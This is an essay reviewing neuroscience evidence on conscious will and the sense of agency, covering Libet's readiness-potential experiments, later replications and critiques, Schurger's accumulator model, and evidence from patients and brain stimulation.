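*Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (Evans, Gale and colleagues, 2015) gives some reason to think that what a person is trying to do also affects the feeling of control. Participants controlled a device through their brain activity. They usually felt less control when the feedback did not match the activity the computer had decoded, but not when the mismatch corrected an action they were controlling badly. If the feeling depended only on a match with the command, any mismatch should have reduced it.

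Participants in the two studies also weighted the cues differently. Evans's participants, who did not move their bodies, relied mainly on sight, while the paralysed man relied more on feeling, although he had little sensation in his hand. If reliability alone determined the weights, we might expect him to have relied more on sight. Perhaps he gave less weight to the virtual hand because he knew it was only a picture.

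Activity in the man's motor cortex also differed according to his answer, starting about 270 milliseconds after the computer had recognised his command. Much of this difference reflected whether the movement had matched his command. When Serino and colleagues statistically removed the effect of the match, some activity still tracked how strongly he felt that he had made the movement, but only from about 450 milliseconds, and it accounted for at most 3% of the variation. So the motor cortex appears to carry a signal related to the sense of agency, but the signal is weak and comes after the command.

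### Rhythms before the movement

Some of the same researchers then looked for an earlier signal. In *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025) reexamined the trials in which what the man saw and what he felt disagreed. The type of feedback explained very little of his answers on these trials, but the answers were related to a rhythm in his motor cortex that rose and fell about eight times a second. About 250 milliseconds before his hand moved, the rhythm tended to be at one part of its cycle if he later said he had made the movement, and at roughly the opposite part if he said he had not. The strength of the rhythm was not related to his answers.

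The computer needed time to recognise each attempt, and his hand moved on average more than a second after the signal to begin. He had therefore probably started trying to move by the time the rhythm made a difference, even though the rhythm came before the movement and its feedback.

In one task from a wider study of when he felt his intentions, he judged movements as happening earlier when they followed the same part of the cycle. Bertoni and colleagues took an earlier judgement as a sign of stronger agency, because he judged his voluntary movements as earlier than those the electrodes produced by themselves. They acknowledge that this measure needs further testing.

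They also recorded brain activity from the scalps of 30 healthy people who imagined squeezing their right hand to make a virtual hand close. On the trials they analysed, the participants believed that the virtual hand was responding to their brain activity, but it was not. Their ratings of control were still related to the timing of a similar rhythm in the motor areas in the half-second before the hand closed. The pattern was similar in ten more people, who lifted a finger and watched a virtual hand copy the movement after varying delays.

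Like Wegner's I Spy participants, these people were mistaken about their control, yet brain activity before the event helped to predict how much control they felt. This would be hard to explain if the feeling depended only on what happened afterwards. The evidence is still a correlation, and Bertoni and colleagues do not rule out that later signals contribute. They suggest that the rhythm might help to trigger the kind of inference that Wegner described.

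The evidence on other rhythms is less consistent. For *Motor beta oscillations contribute to the temporal binding effect*, Ulloa, Vastano and colleagues studied 28 healthy adults, partly because much of the earlier evidence came from single patients and other unusual groups. Faster rhythms in the motor areas, known as beta rhythms, normally weaken when people move. Ulloa and colleagues found more binding on trials in which these rhythms weakened less. But they also cite an experiment with a robotic hand in which more binding went with greater weakening.

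### An inference that starts early

The claim that the feeling of control is purely after the fact could mean that people feel it only once the action is under way. The comparator model partly supports this, because the brain can't find a match until signals from the movement arrive. A stronger claim is that the brain builds the feeling only from what happens during or after the action. The effects of expectation count against this stronger claim, as do the rhythms before movement, if those findings hold up. Wegner's theory also conflicts with it, since the principle of priority requires a thought that comes before the action. His original theory left out the information in the motor command.

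Wegner's claim that the feeling of control is inferred still holds, though the inference starts earlier and uses better information than he first supposed. Frith, who helped develop the comparator model, says that our experience of agency "is not direct" and depends on unconscious inferences from expectations and sensations. When the brain compares a prediction with a signal, it is working out who caused a movement, and it can get the answer wrong.

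The comparator model also can't settle the inefficacy claim. The forward model predicts from a copy of the command, and its prediction would be the same whether a conscious decision or an unconscious process produced the command. In either case, the coffee drinker's reach would match the prediction and feel like hers.

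## Brain activity before the conscious decision to move

To find out whether conscious decisions start our movements, Libet timed both the brain's preparation for a movement and the person's awareness of wanting to make it. His results are the best-known evidence for the inefficacy claim, although he did not accept it himself.

He built on a discovery that Kornhuber and Deecke made in 1965. Electrodes on the scalp record a slow change in voltage, the readiness potential, which begins up to a second or more before people move at a time they choose. Other brain activity hides the change in any single recording, so researchers record many movements, align the recordings at the moment of movement and average them.

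### A clock and a flick of the wrist

Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, recorded brain activity in six college students and got usable data from five. Each student lay back in a lounge chair and looked at the centre of a round screen two metres away. A spot of light circled the edge of the screen like the second hand of a clock, but completed each turn in 2.56 seconds. The student waited for one full turn and then quickly bent her fingers or wrist whenever she felt like it. In most sessions, the researchers also asked her to let the urge to move come by itself, without planning when to move.

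Electrodes on the participant's forearm detected the start of muscle activity, which counted as time zero, while others on her scalp recorded the readiness potential. A few seconds after each movement, she reported where the spot on the dial had been when she first became aware of wanting to move. This reported time is called W. Each of the dial's 60 divisions stood for about 43 milliseconds. She made 40 movements in a run, and a computer averaged the 40 scalp recordings.

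In other runs, students reported when they became aware of actually moving, or when they felt a faint electrical pulse on the hand. The experimenters delivered the pulses at random times and knew exactly when each one came, so the pulse runs showed how accurately the students could use the clock.

| Event | Average time before the muscle became active |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, in runs where students reported some planning | 1,025 ms |
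| Readiness potential begins, in 20 of the 25 runs without reported planning | 535 ms |
| Student becomes aware of wanting to move (W) | 204 ms |
| Student becomes aware of actually moving | 86 ms |

Libet later rounded the figures for unplanned movements. Brain activity began 550 milliseconds before the movement, and W, the time at which the students reported wanting to move, came 200 milliseconds before it. The students judged the skin pulse to be about 50 milliseconds earlier than it was, so he corrected W to 150. By these figures, the brain began to prepare about 400 milliseconds before the person knew she wanted to move.

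The gap was smaller in the other five runs without planning, where the readiness potential began later and preceded W by only 87 milliseconds on average. Three of the five students said that some of their movements had surprised them because they had felt no urge beforehand. The students also reported moving before their muscles became active, so they were either timing the command to move instead of the movement itself or misjudging the clock.

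### What an earlier signal can show about causes

Libet concluded that the brain begins a voluntary act unconsciously. Even if he was right, the early brain activity might have caused the urge to move, which then caused the movement, or it might have caused the urge and the movement separately. The clock readings would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change the urge without changing the earlier activity, which Libet did not do.

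Timing can rule out a cause only by showing that it came too late. If the coffee drinker became aware of wanting to reach only after her arm was certain to move, her awareness can't have started the reach. So the case for the inefficacy claim depends less on how early the readiness potential begins than on when she becomes aware of the urge and whether she could still have stopped.

### Cancelling a movement

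In *Do We Have Free Will?* (1999), Libet argued that a person can consciously veto a movement after the brain has begun preparing it. He held that a conscious wish to move appears about 150 milliseconds before the muscle acts. In the last 50 milliseconds, the motor cortex activates the nerve cells in the spinal cord, and the rest of the cortex can no longer stop the movement. That leaves about 100 milliseconds for a veto. On this view, actions begin unconsciously, and conscious will lets some proceed and blocks others. Libet noted with approval that this fits the Ten Commandments, most of which tell people what not to do.

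Libet's participants sometimes mentioned an urge that they had suppressed. The equipment missed these cases because it started recording only when it detected muscle activity. So Libet asked people to prepare to move at a set time and then cancel the movement in the last 100 to 200 milliseconds. A large readiness potential still appeared. But since the participants had been told to cancel, they may never have fully intended to move.

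A more serious problem, which Dennett and Kinsbourne also raised, is that the veto might itself begin unconsciously. Libet's own research made this hard to deny. He had concluded from earlier experiments that brain activity must continue for up to about half a second before a person consciously feels a sensation. He thought people don't notice the delay because the brain dates the sensation back to when the signal arrived. If becoming aware of a veto takes as long, a veto that becomes conscious 100 milliseconds before the movement must have begun about 600 milliseconds before it, earlier than the readiness potential usually begins for an unplanned act.

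Libet replied that awareness of a decision is different from its content. He argued that becoming aware of the veto might require earlier unconscious activity, but that this activity need not determine whether the person decides to veto. He also rejected Velmans's suggestion that an unconscious veto could still be the person's own free choice, because we don't hold people responsible for what they do in a seizure. Libet offered no evidence that a veto works as he described, and noted only that nobody had shown otherwise. His comparison with seizures also overlooked that an ordinary unconscious process, unlike a seizure, can respond to reasons.

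Later work has challenged his proposal. Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013), in *There Is No Free Won't*, let people choose between pressing a key at once and briefly holding back. Brain activity recorded at the scalp just before the signal to choose helped predict which they would do. This counts against a veto that is independent of earlier brain activity, but it doesn't show that their conscious choice had no effect, for the same reason that the readiness potential doesn't. *Predict or classify*, a modelling paper, keeps Libet's word "veto" and attributes the vetoing to specific brain networks.

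*Free Will and Neuroscience* describes a game that Schultze-Kraft and colleagues devised to test how late people can stop a movement. After a green light came on, the player waited about two seconds and then pressed a button on the floor with her foot whenever she liked, earning points if she pressed it before the light turned red. At first the red light came on at random. The researchers used recordings from this phase to train a computer to detect her readiness potential, and the computer then turned the light red when it predicted that she was about to press.

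Players could still cancel a movement after the readiness potential had begun. The limit was about 200 milliseconds before the movement, according to *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review of the group's research. Matsuhashi and Hallett, who interrupted people with tones, put it at about 130 milliseconds. The start of the readiness potential therefore does not commit anyone to moving, so it is unlikely to be a finished unconscious decision.

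These limits also bear on Libet's veto. If W comes 150 to 200 milliseconds before a movement and the chance to cancel ends at 200, conscious awareness comes at or after the last moment when it could stop the movement. But the players needed time to see the red light and react to it, so someone who changes her own mind might be able to stop later. And because the players stopped in response to a light, the game can't show whether a person's own conscious second thoughts would have had the same effect.

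### How people date an urge

This evidence depends on W, the time at which people report intending to move. *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, 2023) reviews attempts to measure it, drawing on a 2021 meta-analysis by Braun and colleagues of almost 40 experiments modelled on Libet's. Across 33 studies, people reported the intention to move 122 milliseconds before they moved, on average. In the six studies that allowed the comparison, brain activity began 479 milliseconds before the reported intention. Libet's order of events has therefore held up well, although few researchers have repeated his whole experiment.

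Dominik and colleagues found an average W about 105 milliseconds later than Libet's. They thought this might be because they had not trained people on the skin pulses first. In the pooled data, the gap between W and the reported time of moving was 28 milliseconds longer when researchers asked about an "urge" than when they asked about an "intention". People who were free to cancel at the last moment reported W 408 milliseconds before moving, compared with 283 milliseconds when they always moved. Changing the clock's speed and markings also shifts W, and meditators tend to report it earlier than other people.

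Events after the movement can also change W. In an experiment by Banks and Isham, participants pressed a button that gave no feeling of a click, and a beep signaled each press. The researchers secretly delayed the beep by 5 to 60 milliseconds, and the later it came, the later people said they had decided to press. When people watched their hand on a video delayed by 120 milliseconds, they reported W 44 milliseconds later. Lau and colleagues found that a magnetic pulse to an area involved in preparing movement shifted W by 16 milliseconds, even though the pulse came 200 milliseconds after people had moved.

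A delayed beep can't change when an urge occurred, so people must partly infer W from what happens afterwards. This is good evidence for a version of the inference claim about the time of an intention instead of its authorship. It also supports Dennett and Kinsbourne's warning that W is a judgement about time rather than a direct reading of it.

Libet and colleagues also treated wanting, urging, intending and deciding as much the same thing. Mele, who co-wrote the review, distinguishes wanting from intending. He gives the example of a man who wants to go to two parties held at the same time, one in San Diego and one in San Francisco. His wants leave open which party he will attend, and only his intention settles it. Similarly, a student in Libet's chair who notices an urge to move may not yet have decided to act on it. If so, W could mark the start of wanting, and the student could decide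 later or simply let the urge lead to the movement.

None of these errors is large enough to close the gap, typically several hundred milliseconds, between the start of the readiness potential and W. But they are easily large enough to move W from one side of the point of no return to the other. The clock therefore can't establish the inefficacy claim's premise that awareness comes too late to affect the movement.

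There is also little sign that the readiness potential determines when people feel the urge to move. If it did, earlier readiness potentials should accompany earlier urges. In a 1999 experiment by Haggard and Eimer, the readiness potential began later on trials where people reported an earlier W. A different signal, the difference in activity between the two sides of the brain as one hand prepares to move, did roughly follow W, but another group failed to replicate this. Keller and Heckhausen also found readiness potentials, though smaller ones, before small movements that people made without noticing while they counted down by threes.

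### Predicting a choice seconds ahead

An error of a hundred milliseconds matters much less if the brain activity comes several seconds before the decision. *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) reported such activity. People lay in a brain scanner and watched letters that changed every half-second. Whenever they felt the urge, they chose one of two buttons, one under each index finger, and pressed it at once. They then identified the letter that had been on the screen when they decided. They usually took about 20 seconds to act, and in 88.6% of cases they reported deciding within the second before they moved.

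Soon and colleagues trained a computer program to recognise patterns of brain activity that tended to go with a left or a right choice. The frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, carried information about the choice 7 seconds before people said they had made it. The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind the activity of nerve cells by a few seconds, so the activity may have come up to 10 seconds before the reported decision. A region towards the back of the brain also helped to predict the choice. Other areas, which help to prepare movement, gave some indication, up to 5 seconds ahead, of when people would act.

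The predictions were weak, though better than chance. Liljenström (2021), in *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, puts their accuracy at 60% at most, where guessing would give 50%.

This might be because the scanner gives a blurred picture of a decision the brain has already made. Or the brain might not have decided yet and only be leaning one way, like a shopper who tends to reach for the product on the right. Nothing was at stake in choosing left or right, so a slight lean might easily determine the choice. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. The researchers described the early activity as shaping the decision, and according to a report on Medical Xpress (2008), they cautioned that they didn't know where the final decision was made or whether a person could still reverse a choice the brain had prepared.

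In a later study, the same group had people choose freely between adding and subtracting numbers, and could predict the choice about 4 seconds ahead. Recordings from single nerve cells in epilepsy patients, who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons, also show activity that builds up hundreds or thousands of milliseconds before W. The early activity is therefore not a quirk of scalp recordings, but it is harder to say what the activity is.

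### A ramp without an early decision

A gambler plays a fair game and goes home whenever she is 100 dollars ahead. If we line up all her winning evenings at the moment she left and average her winnings backwards from there, the average climbs smoothly towards 100 dollars. The climb appears because we chose the evenings by how they ended, not because something an hour before she left made her win.

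Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, suggested that the readiness potential arises in much the same way. In their model, a quantity *x* stands for how close the motor system is to producing the movement, and the person moves when *x* reaches a threshold. Over each tiny interval of time d*t*, it changes by

d*x* = (*I* − *kx*) d*t* + *c* d*W*

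Here *I* is a steady push towards moving, which reflects the participant's knowledge that she is supposed to move before long. The leak, *k*, pulls *x* back down, and pulls harder the higher it gets. The last term adds a random step up or down, and *c* sets the typical size of these steps. (d*W* is the usual symbol for such a step and has nothing to do with the reported time W.)

Schurger and colleagues set *I* at 0.11, *k* at 0.5, *c* at 0.1 and the threshold at 0.298. Without the random steps, *x* would level off at *I*/*k*, or 0.22, and the participant would never move. The steps make *x* vary around that level, typically by about 0.1 in either direction, until it eventually reaches the threshold and she moves.

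Each value of *x* starts from the one before, so *x* can't jump. If it is at the threshold now, it was probably fairly high a moment ago, and further back it was probably closer to its usual level. For a process that has settled into this kind of wandering, the average level *s* seconds before a moment when it stands at 0.298 is

0.22 + 0.078 × e^(−0.5*s*)

The average is 0.249 two seconds before the movement, 0.267 one second before and 0.281 half a second before. It curves upwards to the threshold, as the readiness potential does. In the model, the person moves the first time *x* reaches the threshold, so the average leaves out any run that got there earlier, which makes the rise steeper. But two seconds before a movement, nothing had yet determined that it would happen. From the same level, *x* could just as easily have drifted down again, and the recording would then not have been in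 the average.

To test the model, Schurger and colleagues had 16 people do Libet's task. They chose the model's settings to match how long people waited before moving, then used the same settings to predict the readiness potential. The prediction fitted its shape up to 150 milliseconds before the button press, accounting for 96% of the variation.

They then added random clicks to the task and told participants to press the button as fast as possible when they heard one. If activity is always drifting towards and away from the threshold, people should react fastest when it is already high at the time of the click. The scalp recordings before the fastest third of responses did show a shift in the same direction as the readiness potential, beginning well before the click. This shift could not have been preparation for the click, because participants couldn't predict when it would come. The researchers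 also left out the rare trials on which people said they had been about to move anyway.

Schurger and colleagues applied the model to someone reading the newspaper with a cup of coffee within reach. She has put it there to drink, so she will pick it up sooner or later, but a random fluctuation may determine exactly when. On this account, the decision to move now comes when activity crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the movement. That is close to the average W, so people may report the time of their decisions fairly accurately.

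Schurger and colleagues' model weakens the inefficacy claim by removing the early unconscious decision on which the claim relied. It doesn't show that the conscious decision helps cause the movement, because it has no term for awareness, and crossing the threshold could set off the movement and the feeling of deciding separately. Schurger and colleagues also said they had shown only that the readiness potential could arise from random fluctuations, not that it does.

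Other findings suggest that the activity before a movement may not be all noise. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, had people wait for a target on a screen and let them skip ahead whenever they chose. In other runs, people skipped only when told to. Before people skipped of their own accord, their scalp recordings varied less and less between trials, which suggests a consistent process of preparation. A model in which activity climbs steadily, at a speed that varies from trial to trial, can also produce a similar ramp and waiting times. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, revised the original model so that the noise changes gradually, as it does in real brains, and allowed for the possibility that scalp electrodes pick up this noise rather than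 *x*.

### Choices that matter

Random fluctuations can settle when to flick a wrist because there is no reason to do it at one moment rather than another. People do have reasons for most decisions they care about. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, compared the two kinds of decision. In some blocks of trials, 18 participants saw the names of two charities and pressed a key to choose which would get $1,000. In other blocks they saw the same kind of display and pressed either key, knowing that both charities would get $500 whichever they pressed.

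People took the real choices seriously. They averaged 2.33 seconds to make one, compared with 0.99 seconds for an arbitrary press. They chose the charity they had rated higher beforehand 91% of the time, compared with 52% when the choice made no difference.

Maoz and colleagues found a clear readiness potential before the arbitrary presses but no reliable one before the real choices. The voltage sloped significantly downwards in the last second before an arbitrary press in 14 of the 18 people, and before a real choice in only 5. The difference in speed didn't seem to explain this, because the pattern was similar when they compared the people who were quickest at real choices with those who were slowest at arbitrary ones.

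It is hard to prove that a signal is absent. With the original baseline, the data were inconclusive about whether there was any signal before real choices. With a baseline closer to the movement, there was moderate evidence that there was none. Still, the difference between the two kinds of choice was large. This is a problem for the view that the readiness potential is the general mark of an unconscious decision, because it should then appear before decisions about charities too.

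The experiment doesn't show that conscious thought determined which charity got the money, because participants didn't report when they became aware of choosing, and some other unconscious process could have made the choice. But it does mean that researchers can't extend Libet's result to considered choices just by assuming that all voluntary actions begin the same way. Libet had openly made that assumption, comparing his study of wrist movements to measuring the charge of a single electron, which is the same for all electrons.

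### Interrupting people before they move

Since people infer W partly from what happens after they move, some researchers prefer to interrupt them before they move. Earlier studies of this kind found a readiness potential before the interruption when people said they were already preparing to move, and none when they said they were not. This seemed to link the readiness potential to conscious intention.

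Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, suspected that earlier studies had mixed up two situations. Their 24 participants, students at Chapman University in California, waited about three seconds and then pressed the space bar whenever they liked. On some trials a tone sounded first, and participants had to stop themselves from pressing and say whether they had been preparing to move when they heard it. Gavenas and colleagues put trials in a separate group if the participant pressed within 200 milliseconds of the tone, because that person had presumably passed the point of no return.

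In the 20 participants with a visible readiness potential, the recordings before the tone looked the same whether people answered "yes" or "no". The data were about eleven times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. A build-up appeared before the tones that came too late for people to stop their movement. When Gavenas and colleagues put these trials back with the "yes" answers, the earlier result returned. The link between the build-up and conscious intention therefore seems to come from movements that were already under way.

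Libet could accept this result, because he thought that people are unaware of the readiness potential when it begins. Gavenas and colleagues tested a version of the classic theory in which people answer "yes" whenever the build-up has started, but someone who considers the early build-up unconscious would not expect that. Their other findings are harder to fit with Libet's account. By his figures, people become aware of an urge only in about the last 200 milliseconds, when it is nearly too late to stop. Yet participants said "yes" after 27% of the tones, and had stopped every time.

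The researchers favor the explanation that people answer by checking what their motor system does just after the tone. In computer simulations, only Schurger's model reproduced the results, and only if a "yes" depended on whether activity rose in the 200 milliseconds after the tone, not on how high it already was. If this explanation is right, the tone partly creates the intention that people report. But the model also predicts a difference in the recordings after the tone, which the researchers did not see, possibly because the brain's large response to the sound hid it. The answers might also depend on something else entirely, such as a weakening of beta rhythms over the motor cortex before the tone. This weakening was somewhat related to "yes" answers, though one of the statistical tests was inconclusive.

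*Tuning into the brain* (2025), a joint analysis of five earlier experiments, argues that people who have to report an intention use signals like the readiness potential as information, and that in some experiments the signal may even prompt the report. Contrary to the usual account, the paper holds that the readiness potential does not cause the intention or the action. This would explain why W usually falls between the start of the readiness potential and the movement. The proposal is hard to reconcile with the Chapman result if people use the early build-up, but less so if they use only the last part, when movement is close. The analysis places such signals among the latest stages of processing before a movement, which fits the second possibility better.

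Noel, Bockbrader and Bertoni (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, studied the motor command more directly. Their participant was tetraplegic and had the same kind of implant and muscle stimulation as the paralysed man in Serino and colleagues' study. This let them alter the intention, the movement or its effect separately and ask about the timing of each.

The nerve cells fired at about the same time as the participant reported feeling the intention to move. *Primary motor cortex and free will* (2025), an announcement by the Swiss university EPFL, reports that the strength of the firing and the timing of the feeling varied together from trial to trial, but Noel and colleagues write only that they may do so.

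If the felt intention begins when the motor cortex fires, it is too late to be a separate event that caused the firing. But if mental events are events in the brain, the intention might be part of the activity that drives the movement, so the two would have to happen together. The timing fits both accounts. The timing data also come from one person, whose judgements of when the intention and the movement occurred were shifted towards each other, as judgements of a key press and its tone are in intentional binding. That shift may account for some of the match between the feeling and the firing.

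## Patients, brain stimulation and invented explanations

Most of the timing experiments could only compare when things happened, because the researchers did not change anything in the brain. Illness and surgery do change it, and sometimes leave a person moving without feeling that she wills it, or wanting to move without moving. Wegner used such cases to argue that the brain produces actions and the feeling of will separately. He also pointed out that people can sincerely give wrong explanations for what they have just done.

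### A hand with a mind of its own

Wegner and Wheatley describe a woman whose left hand groped for nearby objects and picked at her clothes. It even grasped her throat while she slept, so she slept with the arm tied. She never denied that the hand was hers. Another patient was playing draughts when his left hand made a move he did not want. He corrected it with his right hand, and his left hand made the same move again. A third felt that "someone from the moon" was controlling her hand.

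Neurologists call this condition alien hand syndrome. The review *Alien Hand* (2025) relates its forms to damage at different places along the midline of the brain. After damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobe, the hand grasps and squeezes things within reach. One patient had to use the other hand to stop the affected hand from seizing a burning napkin. After damage to the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, one hand may undo what the other does, for example by closing a book while the other turns the pages.

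These movements are too organised to be reflexes, so a person can evidently make purposeful movements without consciously intending them. But the inefficacy claim is about actions that people consciously intend. The draughts player did not intend the bad move, so if conscious intentions normally cause our actions, we would expect him to feel that he hadn't willed it. He did intend to put the piece back, and he did so with his right hand.

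*Alien Hand Syndrome*, a brain-imaging study, describes a patient whose hand made unwanted movements, though he could also move it deliberately with a lot of effort and concentration. The unwanted movements activated several brain areas that people use in ordinary voluntary movement, along with the inferior frontal gyrus, part of the frontal lobe. *Alien limb syndrome*, which discusses the same case, adds that the patient had a degenerative brain disease and that his deliberate movements of the hand did not activate that gyrus.

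Such findings are hard to generalise from. According to *A Critical Review of Alien Limb-Related Phenomena*, the few imaging studies contradict one another and cover movements as different as grasping and a slow writhing of the fingers. *Alien Hand Syndrome Following Pontine Hemorrhage*, a case report, notes that most of the literature consists of single cases and small series. A damaged brain may also control movement differently from a healthy one.

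### Delusions of control and hypnosis

Some people with schizophrenia have delusions of control. A woman with this symptom might pick up a pen because she wants to write, but be convinced that somebody else is moving her arm. Unlike the draughts player, she does what she set out to do. Supporters of the comparator model think her brain does not properly predict the results of her own movements. In 2000, Blakemore, Frith and colleagues found that patients who had such experiences or heard voices rated a touch on the palm about equally ticklish whether they or the experimenter produced it. Other participants rated their own touch as less ticklish.

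Wegner used his own theory to suggest that patients hear their inner speech as someone else's because the thoughts come without warning and keep coming back. This can't be the whole explanation, since most people's thoughts come without warning and most people don't hear voices.

These patients can also feel agency over movements they didn't make. In 1997 Daprati and colleagues had people move a hand they could see only on a screen. Sometimes the screen showed an experimenter's hand making the same movement instead. Healthy people took the experimenter's hand for their own about 30% of the time, and patients with delusions of control did so about 80% of the time. The patients seem to have trouble telling their own movements from other people's, and they can mistake either for the other.

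The case of the woman with the pen supports the inference claim, because her feeling of will has failed while her movement still fits her intention. It does not support the inefficacy claim, because her intention may well have moved her arm even though she denies it. Schizophrenia also affects beliefs and reasoning generally, so a fault in the feeling of will may not be the only cause of her denial.

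Hypnosis can produce something similar in healthy people. A hypnotist asks someone to hold out her arm and tells her repeatedly that it is getting heavier, until it sinks. Some people then report that the arm went down by itself. This is more puzzling than an alien hand, because the hypnotised person had a thought that came before the movement and matched it, which should have produced a feeling of will. Wegner pointed out that the thought was an expectation ("my arm will fall") and not an intention ("I will lower my arm"), but his three principles don't distinguish between the two.

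Wegner's other explanation is that the hypnotist's suggestion weakens the feeling of will. This resembles the psychologist Stanley Milgram's account of why people in his experiments obeyed instructions to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Milgram thought that people who act on someone else's orders stop seeing their actions as their own.

Some hypnotised people may just say what they think the hypnotist wants to hear. If they are sincere, they may still intend to lower their arms without being aware of it, as the psychologists Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner have proposed. If Dienes and Perner are right, intentions can cause movement without awareness, but we still don't know what awareness adds when it is present.

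The neurologist Mark Hallett classed alien hand and the experience of outside control in schizophrenia as disorders of volition, along with tics and functional movement disorders. *Mark Hallett and the renaissance of functional neurological disorder* quotes a remark from 1873 that patients with functional paralysis say "I cannot", that it looks like "I will not", but that the truth is "I cannot will". If so, willing is more than a feeling, since these patients can't move without it. But "will" here may mean whatever brain process starts a voluntary movement, and that process need not be conscious.

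### Movements and urges from an electrode

The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield operated on people with epilepsy while they were awake, under local anaesthetic. W. W. Norton's *Stimulation of the Conscious Human Brain* explains that he touched an electrode to different parts of the brain to find the places that set off the patient's aura, the sensation that warns of a seizure. He then removed the tissue there, unless it was too close to an area needed for language.

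When Wilder Penfield stimulated patients' motor cortex, they sometimes made movements that looked complex and voluntary. The patients told him that they had not done anything and that he had "pulled it out" of them. Wegner claimed that this makes sense only if the experience of will is added to voluntary action and does not cause it.

But it also fits the opposite view. If a decision normally activates the motor cortex, a surgeon who activates it directly will move the hand without a decision, and the patient will rightly deny having willed the movement. Penfield came to a very different conclusion from Wegner's. In *The electrode, the brain and the mind* (1972), he urged scientists to reserve judgment about the ultimate nature of things, but wrote that the mind "seems to direct brain action" when we pay attention or act voluntarily. He later reported that he had never found a place where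 stimulation made a patient decide anything.

Other surgeons have since come closer. In 1991 Itzhak Fried and colleagues reported on epilepsy patients whose supplementary motor area they had stimulated. This area lies on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, and the readiness potential shows up most clearly above it. A weak current gave patients an urge to move a particular part of the body, and a stronger current at the same place often made that part move. Sjöberg (2021), in *Free will and neurosurgical resections of the supplementary motor area*, quotes Wegner's view that the experience of will may be a link in the causal chain leading to action or "might just be a loose end". Liljenström takes Fried's result as evidence for a link. On this reading, the urge belongs to the early part of a rise in activity that triggers the movement when it gets high enough. But the urge would also come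 before the movement if it were only a by-product of the rising activity, so Fried's result can't show whether the urge helps cause the movement.

Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, produced the urge to move and movement itself separately by stimulating the brains of seven patients during awake surgery. Stimulating the right parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, gave patients a strong desire to move the left hand, arm or foot. Stimulating the left parietal cortex made them want to move their lips or talk. With a stronger current, patients believed that they had moved, although recordings from their muscles showed no activity. When the researchers stimulated the premotor cortex, farther forward, patients' mouths and limbs moved, but they firmly denied that they had moved.

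Discover's report on the study describes two of the patients. When asked whether he had moved, a 76-year-old man said no, but that he had felt a desire to roll his tongue in his mouth. After a stronger current, a 42-year-old man exclaimed that his hand had moved.

National Geographic's *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* presents the result as a challenge to Descartes, because it shows a conscious intention arising from electrical activity in nerve cells. The result is evidence against the idea that intentions come from outside the brain. But it doesn't support the inefficacy claim, because an intention that is brain activity is the sort of thing that could move an arm.

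The separation of urge from movement fits Wegner's view that different processes produce them, but the urge could still normally affect movement. Ordinary intentions might start in the parietal cortex and cause movement through the premotor cortex, and a brief current might imitate the start of this process without completing it. To test whether conscious intentions matter, a surgeon would have to remove the intention and see whether the patient still moved.

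The study was also small, and accounts differ on whether three or four of its seven patients had parietal stimulation. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* notes that one of them had a tumour close to the site, which might have changed how that part of the brain was organised. *The biophysical bases of will-less behaviors* suggests that the stronger current probably activated connected areas as well, so the false belief in having moved may not come from the parietal cortex alone.

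It is also unclear why the patients with premotor stimulation didn't notice that they were moving. Fornia, Puglisi and colleagues (2020) offer two explanations in *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*. The patients had not intended to move, so their brains may have had no prediction to compare with the signals from their limbs. Alternatively, the current may have disrupted an area that people need for monitoring their movements.

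To see what happens when people do intend to move, Fornia and colleagues had 12 patients keep turning a handle with the right hand during surgery. Eight of them had to say "OK" while the movement was going well and "stop" if they had difficulty. Stimulating either the premotor cortex or an area that receives touch signals stopped the hand. When the touch area was stimulated, patients said "stop" every time. When the premotor cortex was stimulated, they said "OK" in eight of nine trials while their hands were not moving. Four more patients answered immediately after premotor stimulation, and all of them said they had moved correctly.

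The patients seem to have been aware of the movement they intended and not of what their hand was doing. This supports the inference claim, though Fornia and colleagues acknowledge that they had few trials and included no false alarms to check how carefully patients answered.

Surgeons also sometimes remove the supplementary motor area to treat a tumour or epilepsy. Patients then have trouble starting to speak or move of their own accord, usually for a few days or weeks. If activity in this area produced both the movement and the sense of wanting to make it, these patients should have lost both. Sjöberg reports that nine of them all denied any lack of will when doctors asked, and said they had tried as hard as they could to follow instructions. Four were answering from memory, but their answers agreed with those of patients who still had the symptoms.

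Sjöberg concludes that the area is a gateway through which plans made elsewhere in the brain lead to movement. The patients also did badly on tests of controlled attention until they recovered, which fits this idea. Their experience suggests that trying depends on other parts of the brain, but it doesn't settle whether conscious effort ever moved their limbs.

### Biasing the choice of hand

Magnetic pulses may influence which movement a person chooses while leaving her sense of choosing intact. In *Focal transcranial magnetic stimulation and response bias in a forced-choice task*, Brasil-Neto and colleagues (1992) told people to wait for the click of a magnetic coil, then choose a hand and lift its index finger. When the pulse went to the motor area on one side of the brain, people more often chose the opposite hand. They were unaware of this bias, which appeared mainly when they responded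 within 200 milliseconds and not at all when they took longer.

Wegner took this as a case of people feeling that they willed a movement that had a hidden cause. But he and Wheatley noted that Brasil-Neto and colleagues did not describe in detail how they assessed whether the movements felt voluntary. The timing also raises a doubt, because someone who moves within 200 milliseconds has hardly had time to hear a click and then choose. The pulse may have sped up one of two movements she had already prepared.

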